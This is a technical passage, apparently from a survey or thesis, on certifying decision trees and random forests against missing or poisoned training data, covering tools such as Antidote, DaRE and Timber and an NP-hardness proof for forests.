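Many trees described as random do not meet this condition. Extremely randomized trees, as described in *DYNFRS* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), draw a few random thresholds for each of several features and keep the candidate that scores best on the training data. A missing cell can change which candidate scores best. It can also change the candidates themselves, because the learner draws thresholds between each feature's lowest and highest values among the rows at the node. Fixing each feature's range in advance makes the candidates independent of the data, and taking the first candidate instead of the best makes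 the choice among them independent too.

Another option is to learn the splits from only the complete rows, then use all the rows to set the leaves' predictions. The complete rows are the same however the missing values are filled in, so the splits are too. But with ten features and 20 per cent of cells missing at random, only about 11 per cent of rows are complete, and the rest would have no influence on the splits.

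A less drastic approach keeps the greedy choice but looks for splits that score better than every alternative by too wide a margin for the missing values to change the choice. Two systems published in 2021 use this idea for machine unlearning, which means deleting a person's row from a trained model without retraining it. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation created the demand for such deletion.

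According to Wang and colleagues, HedgeCut calculates for each split whether a fixed number of deletions could change it. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forest via Method of Images* (2025) adds that at a robust node, only the stored counts need updating. For a split that deletions could change, HedgeCut keeps an alternative subtree and switches to it when necessary. The guarantee covers deletions of up to 0.1 per cent of the rows.

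Brophy and Lowd's DaRE forests need no such limit, because they can rebuild part of a tree when a deletion changes the best split. Each node stores the counts needed to score its candidate splits. After a deletion, the program updates the counts along the deleted row's path and rebuilds a subtree only if another candidate now scores better. The nodes near the top, which take the most computation to rebuild, can use random splits instead of greedy ones. On a bank-marketing dataset, using random splits in the top ten layers raised the test error by only about 0.35 percentage points, though the layers below still used greedy splits.

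The experiments with DaRE indicate how stable greedy splits are. Over 14 datasets, the version with no random layers deleted a randomly chosen row about 257 times faster than retraining, on average. When Brophy and Lowd picked the most disruptive of 1,000 candidate rows each time, it was still 52 times faster. So deleting one row seldom changes a split near the top of a tree. Deeper nodes hold fewer rows, so each row has more influence there, and the subtrees DaRE had to rebuild were more often deep ones.

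Missing values are harder to certify against than deletions. For binary features and two labels, changing how one missing value is filled in moves one row across a split and changes that feature's cost by less than 2, on the scale used above. A root split is therefore certain to beat another if its cost is lower by at least twice the number of missing values in the two columns. When 1 per cent of each column is missing, the required margin is 4 per cent of the number of rows, or 8 per cent of the largest possible cost, which is half the number of rows. At 12.5 per cent missing, the required margin equals the largest possible cost, so the rule can hardly ever apply. Calculating an interval for each cost, as Meyer and colleagues do, gives tighter bounds, but Bian and colleagues blanked out at least 20 per cent of the cells. Splits below the root are harder still to certify, because a missing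 value in the root's feature makes it uncertain which rows reach the node.

Later work on deletion has mostly aimed at speed. In DynFrs, by Wang and colleagues, each row appears in only a fraction of the trees, such as a tenth or a fifth. DynFrs tags any subtree that needs rebuilding, then rebuilds only the path that a later query uses. On a large dataset, adding or removing a row took 0.12 milliseconds on average, and answering a query took 1.3 milliseconds. For boosted trees, Wang and colleagues name OnlineBoosting and DeltaBoosting, both from 2023, and note that OnlineBoosting cannot fully remove a deleted row's influence. *FUTURE* (2025) also addresses unlearning for tree ensembles.

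Changing the value that fills a gap amounts to removing one row and adding another, so a system like DynFrs could try hundreds of worlds a second in search of one that changes the prediction. Failing to find one would not prove that none exists. Brophy and Lowd, like Wang and colleagues, define deletion as exact if the updated model has the same probability distribution as a retrained one, even if it differs from the model that retraining with a fixed seed would produce. A changed prediction might therefore come from a fresh random draw rather than the new value.

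### Trees that accept missing values

A practitioner may object that the gaps don't need to be filled, because popular tree libraries train directly on tables with missing values. XGBoost, for example, sends a row in a default direction when the cell a split needs is empty. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (Stempfle, Matsson and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, "Missingness Incorporated in Attributes", which treats "missing" as its own category.

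On the 13-row table, a learner that applied the default-direction rule with the Gini cost would try the incomplete row on both sides of the split on A, at costs of 4.44 and 5.35, and keep the side with the lower cost. It would then split on A and predict "−". But if the missing value is actually 0, ordinary training predicts "+". The learner's output doesn't show that the prediction depends on the missing value.

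A default direction also sends all the incomplete rows at a node the same way. In the larger table, sending the four "+" rows to either side gives a loss of 4.44, so this learner would again choose A and predict "−". That prediction agrees with 2 of the 16 possible worlds.

Native handling can still be a good way to predict. An empty cell can itself be informative, for instance when doctors order a test only for patients who seem ill, and filling the cell discards that information. Stempfle and colleagues point out that if the pattern of missing values stays the same after deployment, the best possible prediction needs only the observed values and a record of which are missing. Someone who trains this way and never intends to fill the table has a single training set and a single model. But an analyst deciding whether to pay for the missing values also has to consider the other models that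 filling the table could produce.

Stempfle and colleagues propose a third way to handle missing values, which is to train trees that seldom need them. The method is meant for values that are missing when the trained model is used. In their main example, doctors want to diagnose cognitive impairment, but 77 per cent of patients have had no MRI scan. An ordinary tree tests the scan result first, so it relies on a missing value for all of those patients. The alternative tree starts with a cheap cognitive test and uses the scan only for patients with low scores, who have all had one. It ranks patients almost as accurately, with an area under the curve (AUC, where 1 is perfect) of 0.73 against 0.74.

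The learner finds such trees by penalising a split for each row at the node that lacks the tested feature. A parameter α sets the size of the penalty. On the ADNI dementia dataset, the penalised tree relied on a missing value for 0.1 per cent of test cases, against 11.7 per cent for an ordinary tree, with no loss of accuracy. For a random forest on the same dataset, the share fell from 66.1 to 3.2 per cent. On a life-expectancy dataset, the single tree's share fell only from 18.3 to 12.3 per cent, and its AUC fell from 0.922 to 0.897.

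At moderate values of α, these trees have no certificate against gaps in the training data, because a filled value can still affect the cost of a split. As α grows without bound, however, the learner considers only features that are complete among the rows at the current node. If it also stops splitting when no such feature remains, it builds the same tree in every possible world. The root has the same rows in every world, and the learner compares only known values there, so it makes the same split. Each child node then has the same rows in every world, and the same reasoning applies at each node down to the leaves. The prediction for every test point is therefore certifiably robust, even if the true values lie outside the closed world. The same holds for forests and boosted ensembles built from such trees, provided the random seed is fixed.

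The loss of accuracy depends on the pattern of the gaps. It may be small when fixed rules determine what gets recorded, as when a clinic gives everyone over 65 a cognitive test and scans everyone who tests positive. A tree can then split on age, test result and scan in that order without meeting a gap. Stempfle and colleagues prove that when gaps fall at random, any use of a feature makes a model rely on missing values in proportion to how often that feature is missing. In the tables of Bian and colleagues, every column would almost certainly contain gaps, so the strict learner could not make even its first split and would give every test point the most common label in the table.

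## Training one decision tree on many datasets at once

Fixing the splits in advance makes a tree easy to certify, but it also changes the learner. To certify an ordinary greedy tree, a program must account for every split the learner might choose. *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees*, by Samuel Drews, Aws Albarghouthi and Loris D'Antoni, describes their tool Antidote, the first to do this.

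In their threat model, an attacker may have added up to n fake rows to the table. Nobody knows which rows are fake, so the clean table could be any table left after removing at most n rows. Antidote tries to prove that the trees trained on these tables would all give t the same label. It uses abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that runs an algorithm once on a compact description of many inputs and produces a result that covers the output for each input.

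### How Antidote works

Antidote keeps the description compact in two ways. First, it follows only the path that t takes, since the other branches don't affect t's label. It starts with the whole table, finds a split, keeps the rows on t's side, and repeats until it reaches the maximum depth.

The second idea is to represent a set of tables as a pair (T, n), which stands for every table that results from removing at most n rows from T. If T has 1,000 rows and n = 10, the pair stands for about 10^23 tables but takes hardly more memory than T alone.

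At each node on t's path, Antidote goes through five steps:

1. For each candidate split, it computes an interval for the share of each label on each side.
2. It combines these intervals into an interval for the split's score, where a low score is good.
3. It finds the split whose worst possible score is lowest, and discards every split whose best possible score is higher than that. Any split that could win on some table survives.
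4. For each surviving split, it keeps the rows on t's side. The number n stays the same, unless fewer than n rows are left.
5. It joins the resulting groups into a single pair and returns to step 1.

After the last split, Antidote computes the label shares once more. It certifies t if the lowest possible share of one label is above the highest possible share of every other label.

The method needs two precautions to stay sound. First, a split that leaves one side empty in some of the tables cannot set the standard in step 3, because the learner could not use it on those tables. Second, the learner stops early when all the rows at a node have the same label, so Antidote checks whether n removals could produce such a node and, if so, tracks that case too.

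Drews and colleagues illustrate the method with 13 rows that have one numerical feature and a label, white (W) or black (B):

| Value | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | B | W | W | W | B | W | W | W | W | B | B | B | B |

The learner is allowed one split, and it splits on whether the value is at most 10. Seven white rows and two black rows meet this condition, and four black rows do not. A test point with the value 5 falls in the first group, so the tree labels it white, because 7/9 of the rows in that group are white.

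Now suppose that up to two rows may be fake, which gives 92 possible clean tables. "At most 10" is still a best split in all of them, and t's group always has at least five white rows and at most two black ones, so t is robust.

The group has between five and seven white rows, and between seven and nine rows in total. Antidote could compute a lower bound on the white share by dividing the smallest white count by the largest total, which gives 5/9. But the group has only five white rows when two white rows are removed, which leaves seven rows in total, so the true minimum is 5/7. Drews and colleagues present the simpler formula, but their program computes the exact bound. Either bound is enough here, because the black share is at most 2/7.

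The program makes no such correction for the split scores. On the scale used above, where the Gini index is multiplied by the number of rows, the actual score of "at most 10" varies between 0 and 3.11, but the interval formulas give 0 to 5.14. The formulas multiply the impurity of a group that has lost two white rows by the size of a group that has lost none, and they let the white and black shares vary independently, even though they must add up to one.

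The formulas also give "at most 4" an interval from 1.33 to 13.78, although its true minimum is 4. The two intervals overlap, so step 3 keeps "at most 4". That split would put t in a group of four white and four black rows, where removing two rows could make either color the majority. Antidote's formulas therefore fail to certify t, even though t is robust.

If the score ranges were exact, only the five splits from "at most 8" to "at most 12" would remain. Each puts t in a group where white keeps its majority after any two removals.

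### What joining loses

Even then, step 5 would make the proof fail. The joined pair has to cover every table in any of the five groups. The smallest group has seven rows and the largest has eleven, seven of them white. To cover both, the joined pair must contain all eleven rows and allow six removals, which are the original two plus the four needed to get from the largest group to the smallest. Removing six white rows leaves one white row and four black ones, so the certificate fails.

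Drews and colleagues give an example in which t has the value 4, one row may be fake, and the learner may split the nine rows with values up to 10 at either 3 or 4. Either way, t lands in a group of five rows, and the two possible groups share only the row with the value 4. Kept separate, the two groups represent 12 possible tables. Joining them gives nine rows with up to five removals, which represents 382 possible tables.

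The remedy, which Drews and colleagues call the disjunctive version, is to skip the join and follow each surviving split separately. This version certifies t only if all the branches give the same label. It is never less precise than the plain version, but the number of branches can grow exponentially with the depth of the tree.

Numerical features add another difficulty because a learner usually places its thresholds halfway between neighbouring values in the table, and removing a row creates new neighbours and hence new thresholds. Antidote avoids listing them all by using thresholds that may lie anywhere between two neighbouring values. The result of such a test can be yes, no or maybe, and when it is "maybe" for t, Antidote follows both branches.

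### What Antidote could certify in 2020

Drews and colleagues tested trees of depth one to four on five datasets, with a limit of one hour per test point. Most of their detailed results are for telling ones from sevens in MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The training set has 13,007 images, and they tried to certify 100 test images.

Trees of depth two classified 97.6 per cent of the full test set correctly. At that depth, Antidote certified 38 of the 100 images against 64 fake rows, about half a per cent of the training set. These proofs took about 800 seconds on average, and each covered more than 10^174 possible tables. For one image of a seven, Antidote found a proof against 192 fake rows in 90 seconds.

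On a simplified dataset in which every pixel is either black or white, the disjunctive version certified 52 images at depth three with 64 fake rows, compared with 15 for the plain version. It took 32 seconds per image on average instead of 0.7, and used 1,650 megabytes of memory instead of 150. At depth four with 128 fake rows, the disjunctive version always ran out of time, while the plain version certified one image.

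Tree depth was the main obstacle. On the black-and-white images with 64 fake rows, the disjunctive version took an average of 0.3 seconds at depth one, 0.5 at depth two, 32 at depth three and 933 at depth four. With the original greyscale pixels, which can be split at many thresholds instead of one, every attempt at depth three ran out of time, even with only 0.05 per cent of the rows in doubt.

For the images that Antidote did not certify, the results do not show whether the predictions were fragile or the intervals too loose. For nearest-neighbour classifiers, *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN* (2023) presents a method that can show some predictions to be robust and others fragile, because it also searches for changes to the training data that alter the prediction. For neural networks, *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*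 (2026) presents a sound and exact algorithm. No comparable method appears to exist for greedy trees. Vos, Vos and colleagues (2023), in *Differentially-Private Decision Trees and Provable Robustness to Data Poisoning*, instead change the learner by training trees with differential privacy, which limits how much any single row can affect the result.

### A language for other kinds of change

Meyer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Antidote, extended it to other threat models. Users of their tool, Antidote-P, describe the possible errors in the table by combining three basic types. MISS means that up to m rows are missing, FLIP means that up to l labels are wrong, and FAKE means that up to k rows do not belong in the table.

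The user can also restrict a change to part of the table, for instance to wrong rejections of Black applicants, or combine several changes. The tool treats a combination as adding rows, then flipping labels, then removing rows. Meyer and colleagues prove that this order covers every table that any other order could produce.

Each change needs its own formula for the label shares. Suppose a group has N rows, of which c have a given label. If the group has enough rows of each label, the share of that label lies between

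- c / (N + m) and (c + m) / (N + m) under MISS,
- (c − l) / N and (c + l) / N under FLIP,
- (c − k) / (N − k) and c / (N − k) under FAKE.

In the toy hiring table, the group with scores above 3 has five applicants, four of whom were accepted. A single change of each kind gives these ranges for the share of acceptances:

| Change | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.80 |
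| One absent row (MISS) | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| One wrong label (FLIP) | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| One fake row (FAKE) | 0.75 | 1.00 |

A wrong label has the largest effect because correcting it lowers one label's count and raises the other's. The rest of the method is similar to Antidote's. The tool turns the shares into score intervals, keeps every split that could be best, and follows each one separately. One difference is that a row added under MISS must satisfy the tests on the path it follows, though all m added rows may do so.

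Meyer and colleagues tested the tool on three datasets common in fairness research. COMPAS is used to predict reoffending, Adult Income to predict earnings, and Drug Consumption to predict drug use. For each, they chose the smallest tree depth at which adding another level improved accuracy by no more than one percentage point. This depth was two for Adult Income and one for the other datasets. The table gives the percentage of test points certified when the stated share of the training set may be missing or mislabelled.

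| Dataset | Training rows | MISS 0.1% | MISS 0.4% | MISS 1% | FLIP 0.1% | FLIP 0.4% | FLIP 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1,262 | 94.5 | 94.5 | 85.1 | 94.5 | 92.1 | 7.1 |
| COMPAS | 4,629 | 81.9 | 45.3 | 9.2 | 71.5 | 20.6 | 3.0 |
| Adult Income | 32,561 | 86.9 | 60.9 | out of memory | 72.9 | 34.8 | out of memory |

Meyer and colleagues attribute the differences to how cleanly the first split separates the labels. The normalised cost of that split is 0.45 for COMPAS, 0.35 for Drug Consumption and 0.30 for Adult Income. This fits the low rates for COMPAS but can't fully explain the results, because Adult Income has the cleanest first split but lower rates than Drug Consumption. The Adult Income trees are a level deeper, so the learner has more choices and the intervals can widen further.

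The rates also differed by race and sex. With up to 0.4 per cent of the COMPAS labels in doubt, the tool certified the predictions for 50.4 per cent of white women, 38.8 per cent of white men and no Black people. The best first split was the same for every group, but it separated the labels less cleanly among Black people, with a score of 0.46 against 0.41 for white women (lower is cleaner). To check whether loose intervals alone explained the gap, Meyer and colleagues randomly altered the table and retrained. More predictions changed for Black people than for white people, which suggests that the difference is real.

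The results depend heavily on which labels are assumed to be open to error. When only the positive labels of Black people could be wrong, to represent excessive policing, the tool certified about half of every group at 0.4 per cent. From 1.1 per cent upwards, it certified 32.9 per cent of white people and no Black people. When only the negative labels of white people could be wrong, to represent lenient policing, the gaps between groups almost disappeared and Black men had the highest rate.

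### From absent rows to missing cells

MISS covers absent rows, not missing cells, and neither Antidote nor Antidote-P has an operation for a row that is present but incomplete.

MISS can still give a sound certificate against missing cells. If r rows have gaps, one can delete them and run Antidote-P on the complete rows with m = r. Every possible world consists of the complete rows and r others, so MISS covers them all. This improves on the earlier idea of keeping the incomplete rows and allowing for both r removals and r additions. On COMPAS, the certified share was 81.9 per cent when allowing for absent rows alone, but only about half when allowing 0.1 per cent of the rows to be fake and another 0.1 per cent to be absent.

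But r grows quickly with the number of gaps. If a table has ten features and 1 per cent of its cells are missing at random, nearly 10 per cent of its rows are incomplete, far more than the tool could handle. If the incomplete rows outnumber the complete ones, no prediction can pass, because under MISS all the added rows can have the rival label and land in t's leaf. With eight features and 20 per cent of the cells missing, incomplete rows outnumber complete ones by about five to one.

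A certificate designed for missing cells could use what is known about each incomplete row. In the hiring example, suppose the score of one of the four accepted applicants is missing. The share of acceptances in the upper group is then 4/5 if that applicant belongs there and 3/4 if not. This range, 0.75 to 0.80, is much narrower than the range for an absent row.

### A derivation for missing cells

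No published tool appears to work this way, but we can derive one by combining Antidote's search over splits with the count of "must" and "may" rows for fixed-structure trees. The derivation below assumes two labels and a fixed list of candidate splits. Dividing numerical features into fixed bins, as Bian and colleagues do, provides such a list and keeps the thresholds from moving.

At the root, every row is present in every world. A row with a known value for the split's feature goes to a known side. A row with a missing value may go to either side if its allowed values include some on each. The split's score depends only on how many of these undecided rows of each label go to t's side, so a program can find the exact lowest and highest scores by trying every combination of the two counts. It then applies Antidote's rule, keeping every split whose lowest score is no higher than the smallest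 of the splits' highest scores.

In the earlier table with features A and B, one "+" row had no value for A. A's score can be lower or higher than B's, so the program keeps both splits. The two splits give t different labels, so the program correctly does not certify t. In the larger version of the table, where A is missing from all four "+" rows, A's score lies between 4.44 and 5.71, and B's is 4.61. The program again keeps both splits and does not certify t, so it avoids the error of checking only the two extreme worlds.

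Below the root, the program keeps a set of "must" rows and a set of "may" rows for each path, as for a fixed-structure tree.

The scores are harder to bound here because "may" rows can be absent. For each label, the possible numbers of rows on the two sides of a split form a region with at most six corners. The Gini cost is concave in these numbers, so it is lowest at some combination of corners, one for each label, and the program has at most 36 combinations to check. The cost of leaving the node unsplit with all its "may" rows present is a safe upper bound. A numerical search for the maximum would give a tighter one.

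When the program reaches the maximum depth, it applies the rule for a fixed-structure tree to each path it has kept, and certifies t if the same label wins on all of them. It also has to treat a node as a possible leaf if the learner might stop there early, for instance because all the rows there could have the same label.

This certificate is sound. In any possible world, the split that the learner chooses scores no worse than any other, so the program cannot have discarded it. The rows that follow t in that world include all the "must" rows and no rows outside the two sets. The same reasoning applies at each level, so the program keeps the path that t takes in that world.

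The certificate is not exact. The count at the end of each path is as tight as possible for a fixed path, but the program may follow a path that the learner would not take in any world. It may also combine a path with a filling of the leaf that would have led the learner to choose another path. Both errors occur because the program considers each score separately, even though a single missing cell in A can affect the scores of all the features below a split on A.

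Running time limits the depth, as it does for Antidote. With 18 features in five bins each, there are 72 candidate splits. If the program could discard none of them, it would follow 5,184 paths at depth two and nearly 27 million at depth four. Paths that apply the same splits in a different order contain the same rows, so the program can merge them without losing precision. At depth four, that leaves about a million sets of four different splits, and the program has to count the rows for each set.

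### How many gaps such a certificate could tolerate

A simplified case gives an idea of the limits. It has two equally common labels, and all the features are binary. Each feature is 1 in a share q of the "+" rows and 0 in the same share of the "−" rows, so a feature with q = 1 predicts the label perfectly and one with q = 0.5 is useless. A share p of the cells is missing at random.

In the least favourable filling, every missing cell breaks the pattern, and the feature matches the label in only (1 − p)q of the rows. In the most favourable filling, it matches in (1 − p)q + p. A feature with share q is therefore certain to beat another with share r at the root only if q − r is greater than p / (1 − p). The Naive Bayes test needs the same margin between two labels.

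With 20 per cent of the cells missing, a feature that matches the label in 90 per cent of rows is certain to beat one that matches in less than 65 per cent. Once a third of the cells are missing, even a perfect predictor is not certain to beat a useless feature. Tighter intervals would not change this, because each column can be filled independently at the root, and some ways of filling in the missing cells make the useless feature win.

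A changed split may not change the prediction, because t may get the same label on both paths. But the count in the leaf needs a similar margin. If the features are independent within each label, and a share q of one label's rows and a share r of the other's pass each test on the path, the first label wins only if q − r is again greater than p / (1 − p). This kind of certificate is therefore more likely to be useful for tables with a few per cent of their cells missing than for those in Bian and colleagues' experiments.

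### The view from the attacker's side

A certificate gives an amount of change to the training data that cannot alter a prediction, while a successful attack gives an amount that can. The closer the two amounts are, the less remains undecided. For many test points in Meyer and colleagues' experiments, the tool could not certify the prediction, and random changes to the training data did not alter it.

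A better attack than random alteration might settle more of these cases. In *Timber! Poisoning Decision Trees*, Calzavara, Cazzaro and Vettori (2024) present what they describe as the first attack designed for trees in which the attacker knows the training data and the learner. The attacker may flip a limited number of labels. A simple way to choose them is to try flipping each label in turn, retraining the tree each time, then keep the most damaging flip and repeat. For 5,000 rows and 500 flips, this can require training 2.5 million trees.

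Timber gets the same result with less retraining. For each node, it finds which rows are "stable", meaning that flipping any one of their labels would leave the node's split unchanged. This takes little computation because a flip's effect on a split depends only on the row's label and which side of the split it is on, so there are four cases. When Timber tries a flip, it follows the row down the tree to the first node where the row is not stable, and retrains only the subtree below. On a dataset of spam emails, this cut the running time from 6 hours 55 minutes to 3 hours 7 minutes. A variant that accepts the first damaging flip took under 15 minutes.

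Calzavara and colleagues attacked small random forests, of 2 to 15 trees, by flipping labels in one class. They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. When Timber flipped 10 per cent of the training labels, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.58 on a wine dataset and from 0.92 to 0.70 on the spam dataset. Two general defences, one that corrects suspicious labels and one that trains on small subsets of the data, recovered about half the loss on average.

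These numbers do not show how tight the certificates for trees are. Timber is designed to lower accuracy over the whole test set, while a certificate covers a single prediction. The work on Timber and the work on certificates also used different models and mostly different datasets. Timber changes only labels, whereas filling a missing cell changes a feature value. Calzavara and colleagues leave attacks on trees that change feature values to future work.

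The idea of stable rows could extend to missing cells. A program could fill in the missing cells, work out which of them can take another value without changing any split on t's path, and retrain only when a new value could change one of those splits. It would keep the changes that bring t's label closest to losing its majority. Finding a world where t gets a different label would prove that t is non-robust. Running this search alongside the certificate derived above would show how many test points remain undecided. Nobody appears to have measured this for trees trained on incomplete tables.

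## Random forests: trees that share the same incomplete rows

A random forest classifies t by a vote among its trees, so a certificate for the forest can build on certificates for single trees, such as Antidote's. But the trees are not independent, because a missing cell has one value in each possible world, and every tree that trains on the row containing that cell gets the same value.

With the random seed fixed in advance, as before, a certificate guarantees that retraining on the completed table with the same seed gives t the same label, but it guarantees nothing for other seeds. For a certificate that follows splits, the learner should also derive each node's random draws from the seed and the node's position in the tree. If it takes all its random numbers from a single stream instead, a changed split near the root can alter how many numbers it has used by the time it reaches the next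 node on t's path, and therefore which features it considers there.

An analyst can get a statistical guarantee that doesn't depend on one seed. Suppose she grows 100 trees from independent random seeds and certifies that 65 of them vote "+" for t in every world. If at most half of all seeds led to such trees, the chance of finding 65 or more among 100 would be about 0.2 per cent, so she can be fairly sure that most seeds lead to such trees. If so, a large enough forest grown from new seeds will almost certainly predict "+" for t in every world.

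### Counting certified trees

The simplest certificate for a forest runs a single-tree certificate on each tree, using the rows drawn for that tree and counting a row twice if the learner drew it twice. Let c(l) be the number of trees certified to vote for label l, and u the number of undecided trees, which are certified for no label. The forest predicts l in every world if

c(l) > c(l′) + u for every other label l′

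This is sound because l wins even if all the undecided trees vote for the same rival. With two labels, more than half the trees must be certified for l. If a forest of 101 trees votes 80 to 21 for l, up to 29 of the 80 can be undecided.

Some forests average their trees' outputs instead of counting votes. The popular library scikit-learn does this, as Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) note in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*. For such a forest, the certificate adds up the lowest score each tree can give l and compares the total with the sum of the highest scores the trees can give each rival.

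A tree is the same in all worlds if its random sample omits every incomplete row. But each sample has only about a 37 per cent chance of omitting a given row, so a single incomplete row is in the samples of most trees. With five incomplete rows, fewer than 1 per cent of the samples omit all five.

Counting certified trees is sound but not exact, as a table with three rows shows. Income can be low, middle or high.

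| Row | Income | US resident | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | NULL | yes | "+" |
| 2 | middle | yes | "+" |
| 3 | middle | no | "−" |

The forest has three trees, each with one fixed split. Tree 1 separates high incomes from the rest, tree 2 separates low incomes from the rest, and tree 3 separates US residents from non-residents. A leaf with a tie predicts "−". The test point is a US resident with a middle income.

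| Income of row 1 | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | "+" | "−" | "+" | "+" |
| middle | "+" | "+" | "+" | "+" |
| high | "−" | "+" | "+" | "+" |

Trees 1 and 2 each vote "−" in one world, so only tree 3 is certified, which is not a majority. Yet the forest predicts "+" in all three worlds, because the income in row 1 cannot be both low and high, so trees 1 and 2 never vote "−" together. The number of certified trees can fall much further short of a majority. In a forest with 50 copies of tree 1, 50 copies of tree 2 and one of tree 3, "+" gets at least 51 of the 101 votes in every world, but only one tree is certified.

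Greedy trees can conflict in this way even on binary features. In the earlier 13-row table, filling in the missing value with t's value made the learner choose a split that led to "−". In a tree that always splits on that feature, the same value would add a "+" row to t's leaf.

Splitting the problem into cases recovers some of the lost precision. The program picks a missing cell, certifies the trees separately for each value the cell can take, and requires a majority of certified trees for every value. In the example, two trees are certified if the income is low, two if it is high, and all three if it is in the middle. However, each further cell multiplies the number of cases. A refinement that needs less computation is to take the trees in small groups and work out how many votes each group can lose in a single world. Trees 1 and 2 can lose only one vote between them, so "+" keeps at least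 two of the three votes.

### Forests with a fixed structure

For a single fixed-structure tree, counting the "must" and "may" rows gives an exact answer in linear time. Whether this also holds for a forest depends on how many values the features have. Nobody appears to have published either of the two results below, so the proofs are included.

Suppose there are two labels and every feature is binary. To test whether the forest always predicts "+" for t, we fill each missing cell in the "+" rows with the value that differs from t's, and each missing cell in the "−" rows with t's value. A row stays on t's side of a split only if it has t's value for that feature. This one filling is therefore the worst case for every tree, leaving t's leaf with as few "+" rows and as many "−" rows as possible in any world.

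The program therefore needs to examine only two worlds. It runs the forest on any one world to get a candidate label, then builds the worst world for that label and counts the votes there. If the label still wins, it wins in every world; otherwise, the program has found a world with a different prediction. The test is exact, and it handles ties correctly because it uses the votes from an actual world. For K trees with at most h tests on t's path, it takes O(nd + nKh) steps, which is linear in the number of rows. Counting certified trees gives the same answer in this setting if each tree's certificate is exact, because a tree is then certified for "+" exactly when it votes "+" in the worst world.

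The argument works only when there are exactly two labels. If there is a third, a row with that label can take one tree's vote away from the label under test and another tree's vote away from the strongest rival. The best filling for the rival may then differ from tree to tree.

Features with three or more values cause a different problem. Rows with the rival label are still easy to handle, because filling their gaps with t's values, if allowed, keeps them in t's leaf wherever possible. Getting rows with the label under test out of the leaf is harder. If t has a middle income, some trees exclude high incomes from t's leaf and others exclude low ones, so no single value takes a row out of t's leaf in every tree.

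This makes it NP-hard to decide whether some filling changes the vote. The proof reduces 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, to this one. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, such as "A or not B or C", each with three variables that may be negated. The problem is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies every clause.

To turn a formula into a forest, we replace the income column in the three-row table with one column per variable, whose possible values are low, middle and high. Row 1 has label "+" and is missing its value in each of these columns. Rows 2 and 3 have the value "middle" in all of them, as does t. A high value in row 1 stands for "true" and a low value for "false".

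Each clause becomes a tree. For "A or not B or C", the path to t's leaf requires A not to be high, B not to be low, and C not to be high. Row 1 fails at least one of these tests, and so falls outside the leaf, exactly when its values satisfy the clause. When row 1 is in the leaf, "+" leads by two rows to one. Otherwise the labels tie and the tree votes "−". The tree therefore votes "−" exactly when the clause is satisfied.

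For m clauses, we add m − 1 copies of the tree that splits on residency, which always votes "+". The forest then has 2m − 1 trees, so "−" wins only if all m clause trees vote for it. Filling every gap with "middle" makes the forest predict "+". Some other filling changes the prediction if and only if the formula can be satisfied. An efficient exact certificate for such forests could therefore be used to solve 3-SAT efficiently, which is impossible unless P equals NP.

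The construction can be adapted to slightly different rules. If ties go to "+", a second copy of row 3 restores the effect. If the closed-world rule requires low and high values to occur in the table, we can add non-resident rows in pairs, one with each label. Each pair adds equally to both sides in any clause tree, and none of these rows falls in t's leaf in the residency trees.

The proof uses only one incomplete row and trees of depth three. Depth two is also enough, because it is still NP-hard to decide whether some assignment satisfies at least k of m clauses with two variables each. Adding 2k − 1 − m trees that always vote "+" makes the forest change its prediction exactly when at least k clauses hold. The number of added trees is never negative in the hard cases, because some assignment always satisfies three-quarters of the clauses and k must be larger than that.

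Many practical cases are easier than the worst case. If t's value for a feature is the lowest or highest allowed, or if every tree splits the feature at the same threshold, one value again takes a row out of as many leaves as possible. Each other gap in the rows with the label under test needs only two candidate values, the lowest and the highest. With s such gaps, checking 2^s fillings gives an exact answer for two labels. Ten such gaps require 1,024 checks, however many gaps the rival label's rows have.

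### The same clash when the test input changes

Researchers who study attacks on trained models have found the same conflict between trees. They keep the forest fixed and ask whether a small change to the test input can alter its prediction. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with three trees that split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. The input has the value 11, and an attacker can change it by up to 2. Lowering it to 10 or less makes one tree misclassify the input, and raising it above 12 makes another misclassify it. No value does both, so the forest is robust even though two of its three trees are not.

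Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a tree ensemble gives any input a positive score. Their proof turns each clause of a 3-SAT formula into a tree. In that tree, an input that satisfies the clause reaches a leaf with a score of 1, and one that violates it reaches a leaf with a large negative score. The trees' scores therefore have a positive sum only if the input satisfies every clause. The proof above follows the same pattern, with an incomplete training row in place of the test input.

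Kantchelian and colleagues wrote the problem of finding the smallest input change that alters a prediction as an integer program, a set of linear equations and inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. One set of variables records which split conditions are true, and another records which leaf the input reaches in each tree. Constraints keep these variables consistent, so that a value recorded as below 3 is also recorded as below 5. A further constraint requires the total score to change sign, and a general-purpose solver searches for the smallest change that satisfies all the constraints.

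On images of handwritten twos and sixes, the solver found exact answers for an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees of depth four and for a forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a boosted ensemble of 1,000 trees of depth six on altered images to make it harder to fool. The solver had not finished on that ensemble after a day.

#### Cliques and boxes

In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019) use the fact that each leaf covers a "box" of inputs, with a range of values for each feature. For one tree, they check every leaf that the altered input could reach, which takes time linear in the size of the tree. For an ensemble, they draw a graph with a point for each reachable leaf and an edge between leaves of different trees whose boxes overlap. A clique is a set of leaves, one per tree, in which every pair is joined.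 If every two boxes in a set overlap, all of them share some input, so a single input can reach all the leaves in a clique. The prediction is robust if no clique gives a different label.

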